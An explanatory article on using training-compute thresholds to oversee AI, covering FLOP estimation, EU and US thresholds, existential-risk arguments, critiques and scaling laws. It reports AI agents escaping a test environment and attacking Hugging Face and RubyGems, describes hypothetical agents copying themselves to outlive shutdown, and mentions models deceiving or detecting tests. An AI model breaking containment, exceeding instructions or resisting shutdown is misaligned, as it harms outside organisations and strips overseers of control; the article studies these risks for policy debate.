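# Existential-risk arguments for overseeing AI training by computing power

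## Training compute, thresholds and the kinds of risk at issue

A compute threshold is a rule that selects AI models for oversight by the amount of computation used to train them. Depending on the rule, a developer whose training run exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations must notify the government, submit test results, apply for permission or, in the strictest proposals, stop training. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10^26. One of the main reasons supporters give for these rules is that very capable AI systems could cause harm on an unprecedented scale, up to human extinction.

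### Counting the operations in a training run

An AI model such as the language model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During a training run, computers feed data through the model, compare its predictions with the data, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a large run processes trillions of them. Developers first pre-train the model on a huge and varied body of data. They then refine it by fine-tuning it on narrower data or by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely.

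The computation in training is arithmetic, mostly on numbers in floating-point notation (the computer's version of scientific notation). Each addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total for the whole run. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and the rate to its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. In a week at that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The two units are easy to confuse in legal texts, because the American order set one threshold for training runs in operations and another for computing clusters in operations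 per second.

Nobody counts the operations one by one. For a language model the usual shortcut is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out in a study for the European Commission's research centre. To make a prediction from one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2N operations. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, another 4N. That makes 6N for each token, and there are D tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs

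6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

slightly over the European line.

The shortcut formula omits some computation, mostly in the part of the model that relates each token to the others in a passage, where the amount of computation grows with the length of the text. The omission rarely matters much. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%.

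A wrong value for N causes a far larger error. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only a fraction of the parameters for any one token, so N should count only the active ones. *UberWeb* (2026) lists the open model Trinity Large with 400 billion total parameters, 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active count, but using the total by mistake would give about 4.1 × 10^25, which is some thirty times higher and above the European threshold.

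The other way to estimate training compute starts from the machines:

C = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs in its method notes, *Estimation*.

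According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two, even when an outsider has to guess some inputs. They recommend the hardware method to regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals little about a model's design. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the design because a hardware estimate generally needs an assumption about utilisation. The recommendations differ mostly because a regulator can ask a company for its utilisation records, while Epoch AI has to work from what developers publish.

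Deciding which computation belongs in the total is harder than either calculation. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training. They found that fine-tuning usually added around 1%, and that the largest addition they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14%. A year later, Erben and colleagues observed that companies were building models specialised in reasoning, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only developer they named that had shared details of how it trained such models. Published totals may not measure the same thing. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) applies 6ND to its own model but leaves out reinforcement learning, and notes that the figures it collects for other models cover different stages of training.

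EU law counts training compute more broadly. In the compute annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission tells companies applying the AI Act to include, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 artificial training samples and keeps ten, the computation behind all 100 counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count. Companies may choose their own estimation method so long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. This tolerance matters near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a company that reports 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in good faith may have used only 8.4 × 10^24.

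### What 10^25 and 10^26 look like in a data centre

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each, close to that of Nvidia's H100 at the usual 16-bit precision, and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290 days. One chip would need nearly 800 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

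Electricity use is another way to gauge the scale. Epoch AI multiplies an H100's 700 watts by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads, which gives roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. On the same assumptions, fleets of different sizes compare as follows.

| Chips | Power | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 290 days | 8 years |
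| 10,000 | 14 MW | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 138 MW | 3 days | 29 days |

Erben and colleagues estimate that leading developers' training runs usually last two to four months. A run of that length needs roughly 24,000 to 48,000 H100 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP, and a tenth as many to reach 10^25. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. In July 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI had the first installation with 100,000 H100s, enough to pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

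Training runs at the compute thresholds cost less than the numbers may suggest. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $7 million and one of 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million, assuming a rent of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they called optimistic. At the same rent and 40% utilisation, the runs would cost about $12.5 million and $125 million. Neither estimate includes salaries or the experiments that precede the final run. These sums are small for the largest technology companies but very large for a university laboratory, which is partly why compute thresholds appeal to people who want oversight without burdening small developers.

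The time needed to reach a threshold also depends on numerical precision. Chips typically run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer who trained at 8 bits with the same utilisation could cross 10^25 operations on the 10,000-chip fleet in about two weeks.

### Four uses of a threshold

A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations can impose different duties on a developer. The lightest is **reporting**, in which the developer tells an authority that a large run is planned or under way and describes the precautions. The American order of 2023 mainly required reporting, and it also required companies to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. A threshold can also **trigger evaluation**, which obliges the developer to test what the model can do and deal with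 any risks it finds. The EU's AI Act combines this with a duty to notify. Under **licensing**, the developer needs permission before going further. Pistillo and colleagues cite a framework from US senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King that would have used a compute threshold for notice, for evaluation and for a licence before deployment. A **compute cap** forbids training above the threshold.

A rule set at 10^25 FLOP would affect the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model from the worked example, which takes about 35 days to train on 10,000 chips, differently depending on its type. Under a reporting rule, the developer files the paperwork and continues training. An evaluation rule adds the cost of testing and may lead to changes to the model before release. Under a licensing rule, the authority can refuse permission, and the developer has to plan for that. Under a cap, regardless of any test results, the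 developer must either stop training on day 29 or cut the model or its training data by a sixth from the outset.

A cap is therefore the most demanding rule for developers, and it also relies most on compute being an accurate measure of risk. When a threshold catches a harmless model, a reporting rule wastes some staff time, but a cap prevents the model from being built. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, which regulators cannot measure directly. They argue that compute should serve as an initial filter that prompts closer examination and, apart from a few precautions, should not determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. They add that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. Their arguments for reporting at 10^25 therefore do not justify a prohibition at that threshold.

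### Kinds of risk

How much a government may ask of developers also depends on which risks it wants to prevent. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events grave enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) use the same two terms in a risk assessment for the US government. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people, and from which societies recovered within a generation, would be a global catastrophe, while one that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe.

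In much of the debate about AI, "existential" risk also includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as people surviving but never again having a say in how the world is run. AI statutes give "catastrophic" a narrower and more practical meaning, with thresholds for deaths, injuries or money lost. Evidence that AI could help cause a disaster with a thousand victims does not show that it could cause human extinction, and lawmakers can legislate against such a disaster without taking a position on extinction.

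Risks also differ in how the harm comes about. In **misuse**, a person uses the model to cause harm. For example, a terrorist group with no trained biologist could use a model's help to make a dangerous pathogen. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a statement issued in London in April 2026, in which an international group of experts warned that frontier models are lowering the expertise such an attack requires.

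In **loss of control**, the system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. For example, a company might put an AI agent in charge of its servers, and the agent might copy itself to rented machines elsewhere, where the copies keep running after the company shuts the original down. Nobody intends the harm in such a case, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists loss of control under malfunctions, and biological and chemical risks under malicious use.

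Definitions of loss of control vary, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear one in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, defines it broadly as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", a definition reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The International AI Safety Report's definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, is stricter. It requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". An agent that resisted shutdown for an afternoon might meet the EU definition but probably not the Safety Report's.

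Both routes can lead to disasters of different sizes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction, and a misused pathogen could in principle kill a few people or nearly everyone. When someone cites "AI risk" to justify a rule about training, it helps to know which route and size of disaster they have in mind, because a safeguard against terrorists may do nothing about a runaway agent.

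The case for overseeing AI training by computing power rests on three claims: very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps an existential one; governments must address that danger during training, because rules on the finished product would not be enough; and training compute can be used to identify which training runs need oversight. A critic can accept the first claim and still want rules only on how people use AI, or accept the first two and deny that counting operations is a good way to pick out the right models.

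## Why catastrophic risk is said to require oversight of training

Supporters of compute thresholds start from the scale of a possible disaster and conclude that governments must examine AI models before the public can use them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Highly capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.
2. Dangerous capabilities can appear before anyone has tested for them.
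3. Once a model exists, thieves can steal it, competitors can copy it and its developer can use it internally, so remedies that begin at release come too late.
4. Developers do not bear the full cost of a disaster, so they spend too little on preventing one.

If the premises hold, a public authority must know about the most capable models, and be able to act, before or during training.

### A catastrophe that nobody can reverse

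In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value on many theories of value, because an existential catastrophe would irreversibly destroy humanity's entire future as well as the people alive at the time. He proposes a rule, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

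Toby Ord, another philosopher, argues in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that protection against existential catastrophe has to come first, because humanity cannot learn from such a catastrophe afterwards. Societies usually make dangerous technologies safe by trial and error. After an aircraft crash, for example, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules. There is also no record from which to estimate the danger, since, as Bostrom told the journal Global Policy, an existential catastrophe has never happened in human history.

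This reasoning applies to any threat to humanity's future, so supporters need a further argument to connect it with AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares supply one in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They stress that engineers do not write a modern AI system's goals. Training adjusts billions of parameters until the system scores well, which it can do while pursuing something its developers never intended. They argue that a superhuman system with such goals would take resources that people need to live and prevent anyone from correcting it, so its developers would have to get its goals right at the first attempt.

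The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at minor ones. If a robot broke traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it important work.

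The two sides disagree about whether good behaviour at low stakes predicts good behaviour at high stakes. It may not if a system can tell when it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, but treat it as an engineering problem that better detection can solve. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that detection would work on a system far more intelligent than its examiners. Nobody has built such a system, so the claim that AI could cause human extinction remains an inference about future technology.

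David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written several critiques of existential-risk reasoning, grants for the sake of argument that the risk is high and attacks the step to enormous value. His 2023 paper *High Risk, Low Reward* uses a simple model. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

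Suppose each century is worth v and carries the same existential risk r. If a policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk and changes nothing afterwards, the expected value of the future rises to v(1 − r + fr)/r, a gain of fv. With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries in expectation, and eliminating this century's risk raises that to five. Whatever r is, the gain cannot exceed the value of one century, because the survivors still face the same risk in every later century.

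Reducing extinction risk now is far more valuable if the risk falls sharply after the present period and stays low. Ord expects that it can, while Thorstad finds the case for it weak. The argument for overseeing training does not depend on who is right, because even if only this century counts, protecting everyone now alive would justify considerable spending on tests and reports. Thorstad's criticism does more to weaken the claim that a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs any present sacrifice, including the loss of useful models.

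### Capabilities that appear before anyone tests for them

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out the case for acting before release. The contributors to this white paper came from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They described three regulatory problems:

- **Unexpected capabilities:** a model may be able to do dangerous things that its developer neither predicted nor detected.
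- **Deployment safety:** developers cannot reliably prevent harm once many people are using a model.
- **Proliferation:** capabilities spread quickly to criminals and hostile governments that no regulator can reach.

The evidence for unexpected capabilities came from language models of the time. Average prediction error fell smoothly as developers added compute, parameters and data, but performance on particular tasks sometimes jumped. Researchers had seen these jumps in modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi.

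Anderljung and colleagues noted that some researchers dispute these jumps. One sceptical explanation is that they come from the way a test is scored. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish the task about 1% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish it about 36% of the time. An evaluator who measured single steps could have seen the skill improving gradually, while one who tested only the whole task would have seen almost no successes and then frequent ones. If the task is building a weapon, the danger to the public comes from completing it, so a regulator has much the same problem even if the sceptical explanation is right, unless someone is measuring the right steps.

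Capabilities can also grow after training. Users discovered that models solved more problems when asked to reason step by step, and developers gave models tools such as search engines and calculators. Developers can also miss faults before release. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose most rules on model development, mention Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not anticipated.

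These examples support repeated testing better than they support testing during training alone. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that releasing models to groups of users had been a key way of finding out what the models could do. An authority that examined a model only in the laboratory would miss whatever users later discovered. They therefore recommended oversight throughout a model's life, including development. An authority that wants to act before training has a further difficulty, because it has no model to test. Pistillo and colleagues expect more capable models to have dangerous capabilities that existing ones lack, and they want the law to use some indicator available in advance to identify the models that need scrutiny.

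### Theft, copying and internal use

A trained model's parameters, also called its weights, are expensive to produce but cheap to use. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of creating the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, and observed that far more people could afford to misuse such a model than to create one. They also noted that a model could be stolen before its release.

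The white paper gives several examples of how fast models have spread. Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave access to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted the weights on public websites. DeepMind had a model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 seven months after GPT-3's announcement. An open reproduction of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took about two years. The white paper notes that these cases may not be typical and that some were harmless or beneficial.

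Whether a government can withdraw a model after release depends on how the company released it. Nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded, but a government can force a developer to shut down a model that runs only on the developer's servers. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173* (2026), the White House did this in June 2026, when it used export controls to force Anthropic to shut down two newly released models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on a Friday evening. They were still offline a week later. The reason given was a way around the model's safeguards, which Mowshowitz thought was mistaken because the method amounted to asking the model to fix faulty code. The shutdown also caused sudden disruption for customers.

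Withdrawing a product does not stop the use of a stolen copy, and it may not end the developer's own use of the model. Companies use new models internally to write software and do research, sometimes well before customers see them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study with an author at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, calls this internal deployment a key source of both the benefits and the risks of frontier AI. It finds that governance of internal deployment appears to be absent, although the law may already cover it. The study examined more than 20 legal texts and found that most uses of the word "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. Some definitions expressly include internal use.

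Oversight that starts at release misses theft and internal use before release, but this does not show that an authority must intervene during training, since it could inspect the finished model before the company's own staff begin to use it. The case for oversight during training is strongest for security, because a developer has to protect the weights while it is still producing them.

### Who pays for a disaster

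The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) describes the problem in the fourth premise as a market failure. Kolt argues that it arises because leading laboratories are under pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause.

An invented example shows how the second cause works. A company worth $500 billion plans to release a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage to society is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million. Spending $2 billion on a precaution that removed the danger would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the company. Making developers liable for damage helps only up to the point of bankruptcy, and after human extinction no court would exist to enforce that liability.

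Governments face a similar temptation. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), an Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, noted that reducing disaster risk is a global public good. Each country pays the full cost of its precautions but receives only part of the benefit, so countries tend to take too few.

Narayanan and Kapoor think companies' incentives to prevent harm vary with the product. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually trace the harm to the maker, whose reputation suffers at once. Harm from social media is much harder to trace, and market pressure has reduced it less. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

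Recent behaviour fits Kolt's account, though not perfectly. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. *'Beyond our control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that ignored all harm to others would not have waited, but the remark also shows how much ground a company loses by waiting while its rivals keep going. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei sees legislation as the only way to get all developers to take precautions. He has a commercial interest in such a law, since Anthropic would lose less ground by being cautious if its competitors were bound too.

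### What each route to disaster calls for

Misuse, loss of control and self-improvement become dangerous at different points, so a measure that comes in time for one can be too late for another. But public proposals often treat them together. In June 2026, for example, Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

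**Misuse** begins when a malicious person gets access to a capable model. Tests before release can reveal how the model could be misused, and the developer can then add safeguards, restrict access or withhold it. Security matters just as much, because someone who steals the model will not keep the safeguards in place. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal. Neither testing nor security requires a limit on the size of models.

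Loss of control can begin before a model's release, when the developer first gives it tools, network access and a task. Tests due only by the release date would come after months of internal use. The suitable measure is to check the model before the company uses it internally, and to contain it during the tests. According to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026), Amodei's proposals of November 2026 include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model and before it deploys one internally.

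**Self-improvement** means AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Supporters of oversight fear that capabilities would then advance faster than anyone could test them, even if no single model looked alarming, so they want to limit the pace. Amodei has asked Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train new ones. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Some members of Congress want an outright ban on systems beyond human control.

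How much a waiting period would achieve depends on how self-improvement works. Suppose each new generation of models doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months to build. If every generation needs the same amount of research, the next takes six months, the one after takes three, and progress keeps accelerating. If each generation needs twice as much research as the last, because the easy improvements have gone, every generation still takes 12 months. Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that improvements do get harder to find and that bottlenecks would slow the process. Amodei says that progress became drastically faster during 2026, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He can see inside a leading laboratory, so his statement is evidence of acceleration, but it does not show that the acceleration will continue.

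A compute threshold can help with all three routes by identifying which models to test and which laboratories to inspect. A limit on pace also needs a rule about time, since a developer could quickly train several models that each use no more compute than the last.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

Until 2026, most evidence about loss of control came from experiments designed to provoke it. Then AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, attacked real organisations while their developers were testing them. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened* (Forlini, 2026). *'Hit the Brakes'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that hundreds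 of agents took part and attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. It adds that OpenAI's agents had broken into the coding service RubyGems months earlier, and that Anthropic and Meta have also reported autonomous cyberattacks by their agents.

The incidents weaken the assumption that a model can do little harm before release, because systems still under test carried out intrusions against outsiders. Hugging Face went to the FBI without knowing who had attacked it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The public also depended on OpenAI for an explanation. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that the company should share far more detail so that others could learn from the case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute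 for Law & AI, warns that limits on even the European duty to report serious incidents could let similar events go unreported.

The incidents are weak evidence about extinction risk. The agents exceeded their instructions, which is one element of the loss-of-control scenario, but the scenario also requires systems that can keep running despite a determined effort to stop them and can gain enough power to threaten people everywhere. Neither ability appears in these accounts. The Hugging Face attack would probably not count as loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's strict definition. Still, the incidents are evidence against the view that AI agents will stay within their instructions unless a person misuses them.

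The attacks also happened while trained models were in use, so stronger containment during tests might have prevented them without restricting training. Amodei concluded that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. The Foundation for American Innovation draws a different lesson from the attack, which it compares to the Morris worm of 1988. The worm was a student's experiment that spread out of control and disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. It led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, which began with four part-time workers and took years to grow into an effective network. The foundation wants similar institutions for AI agents and warns that banning whole categories of experiment could hold back progress without improving security.

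### Regulating use and building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that the dangers of AI, like its benefits, come primarily from deployment. New methods may advance quickly in laboratories, but organisations take years to adapt their work to a new technology, and they are slowest where mistakes could do serious harm. Regulators therefore have time to watch how people use AI and to make rules for those uses.

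They add that a model often lacks the facts that determine whether a request is harmful. The same request for a persuasive email could be for marketing or for phishing, in which a fraudster tricks someone into giving up a password. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against phishing no matter who or what wrote the message. For biological weapons, they would put the main defences where an attacker has to buy materials and equipment. They group such measures under resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and recover.

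Critics of controls on who may build powerful models consider them hard to enforce and dangerous to rely on. They argue that enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive, because the necessary knowledge is widespread and training is getting cheaper, and that a few permitted developers would become single points of failure. The Hugging Face attack offers some support for this second worry. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026), Hugging Face could not defend itself with frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic, because the US government had made the companies limit their models' cybersecurity capabilities, so it had to use Chinese models instead.

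Slow adoption is a weaker protection against misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), because an attacker does not have to reorganise a hospital or a bank before causing harm. On misuse, they rely instead on the balance between attackers and defenders, and on how briefly any restriction would work. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so keeping a capability from spreading would give defenders only a little time to prepare.

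The same essay gives three marks of "extraordinary" intervention: it responds to anticipated harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. By these criteria, a law requiring developers to report large training runs is precautionary but mild, while a compute cap would be severe even if a legislature passed it. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, protection for whistleblowers and the reporting of adverse events. They consider voluntary evaluations before release a relatively modest intervention that could give defenders time. So they object far more to licences and prohibitions than to an authority's need to know what companies are building.

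*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the online forum LessWrong, disputes the inference that AI will follow the pattern of past technologies because its early effects are slow. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because slowing AI development would weaken defences while adversaries advanced. A person can therefore deny that AI is a normal technology without supporting restrictions on its development.

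The objection is harder to apply to internal deployment, because an AI company can use its own model without waiting for hospitals or banks to change their procedures. It can give the model access to code, computers and research within days of training it, so the slow spread of AI through the economy offers little protection at that stage. Testing, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to filter out badly behaved systems, also failed to keep outsiders safe in July 2026, when the attack happened during the tests themselves.

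Advocates of regulating use rather than training could argue that a government can regulate a company's internal use of a model as it regulates dangerous work in any other industry. An inspector could demand secure test environments and limit what agents may do inside the company, without controlling how much compute it uses for training. This argument works reasonably well for a model that writes office software or searches for security flaws. It works less well when the model is used to build its successor, because a rule on that use is also a rule on training.

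## Why compute was chosen as the measure

If governments are to oversee dangerous training runs, regulators need a way to identify those runs before there is a model to test. Supporters of compute thresholds propose counting the operations used in training. They argue that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and that compute is easier to measure and control than anything else that goes into a model.

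### Scaling laws

The first part of this case starts from scaling laws, which are empirical formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results to the formula

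L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as in C ≈ 6ND. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs. Each term stands for a different source of error:

- **E** is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next.
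- **A/N^a** is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size. It shrinks as N grows.
- **B/D^b** is the extra error that comes from training on a limited amount of data. It shrinks as D grows.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the first estimates of the constants were wrong, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected version is roughly

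L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Compute does not appear in this formula, but a developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between a larger model and more data. The standard derivation, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out, replaces D with C/6N and finds the N that gives the lowest loss. With the corrected constants, the best N and the best D both grow roughly as the square root of compute, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Loss then depends on compute alone:

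L = 1.82 + K/C^0.18

where K is another constant. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the avoidable error that remains. At 20 tokens per parameter, the corrected formula gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.96 | 14.1% |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.91 | 14.8% |
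| 10^26 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.88 | 15.3% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 1.82 | 16.2% |

The last column is e^−L, a geometric average. All these values are extrapolated far beyond the models the formula is based on, so they illustrate the formula's shape and do not forecast any real model's loss.

Compute determines loss only if developers divide it optimally between model size and training data, and they often do not. DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla with the same compute budget, but Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Some developers now depart from the best ratio on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes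 small models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run.

### Average error and particular abilities

A scaling law predicts average error over all kinds of text, but regulators worry about particular abilities. Suppose one token in 100,000 comes from passages about handling dangerous viruses, and a model's loss on those passages falls from 3 to 0.5. The model would then typically give the right token a probability of 61% instead of 5%, but its overall loss would fall by only 0.000025. The formula predicts a fall of about 0.03 between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, more than a thousand times as much, so nobody would notice the new skill by watching the average.

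Researchers have tried to extend scaling laws to individual tasks, with mixed success. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that on some tasks, models get worse as they grow, or get worse before they get better.

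*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, cites a finding that a model's loss corresponds to its capability as long as the training data stay the same, even when developers change the model's size or design. This is more useful to a developer comparing its own models trained on one data set than to a regulator, because competing companies train on different data.

The case for thresholds therefore rests on the looser claim that models trained with much more compute tend to be more capable across many tasks. The history of the field up to 2024 supports this claim fairly well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. It argues that companies kept paying for this growth because more compute reliably improved their models.

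### Compute compared with data and algorithms

Sastry and 18 colleagues from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes name three technical inputs to an AI model: compute, data and algorithms (including the model's design and training method). They argue that four properties make compute the easiest of the three to govern, and rate the inputs as follows.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms |
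|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium |

**Detectability** means that outsiders can tell that someone has the input. A cluster of tens of thousands of AI chips needs a large power supply and an industrial building that usually shows up on satellite images. By contrast, a training data set fits on a rack of hard drives, and an algorithm's code fits on a memory stick. But finding a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing. Learning that requires the owner to monitor and report on customers, which Sastry and colleagues admit raises privacy concerns.

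**Excludability** means that someone can keep others from using the input. Whoever holds a chip can refuse access to it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another at the same time. Data and algorithms can stay secret for a while, but once they are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

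Compute is also **quantifiable**, because anyone can count chips and look up their speed. A regulator can count tokens of text too, but Heim and Koessler point out that there is no agreed measure of their quality, and that good data can make up for having less of it. Algorithms are even harder to measure, since a training method combines many choices that affect one another.

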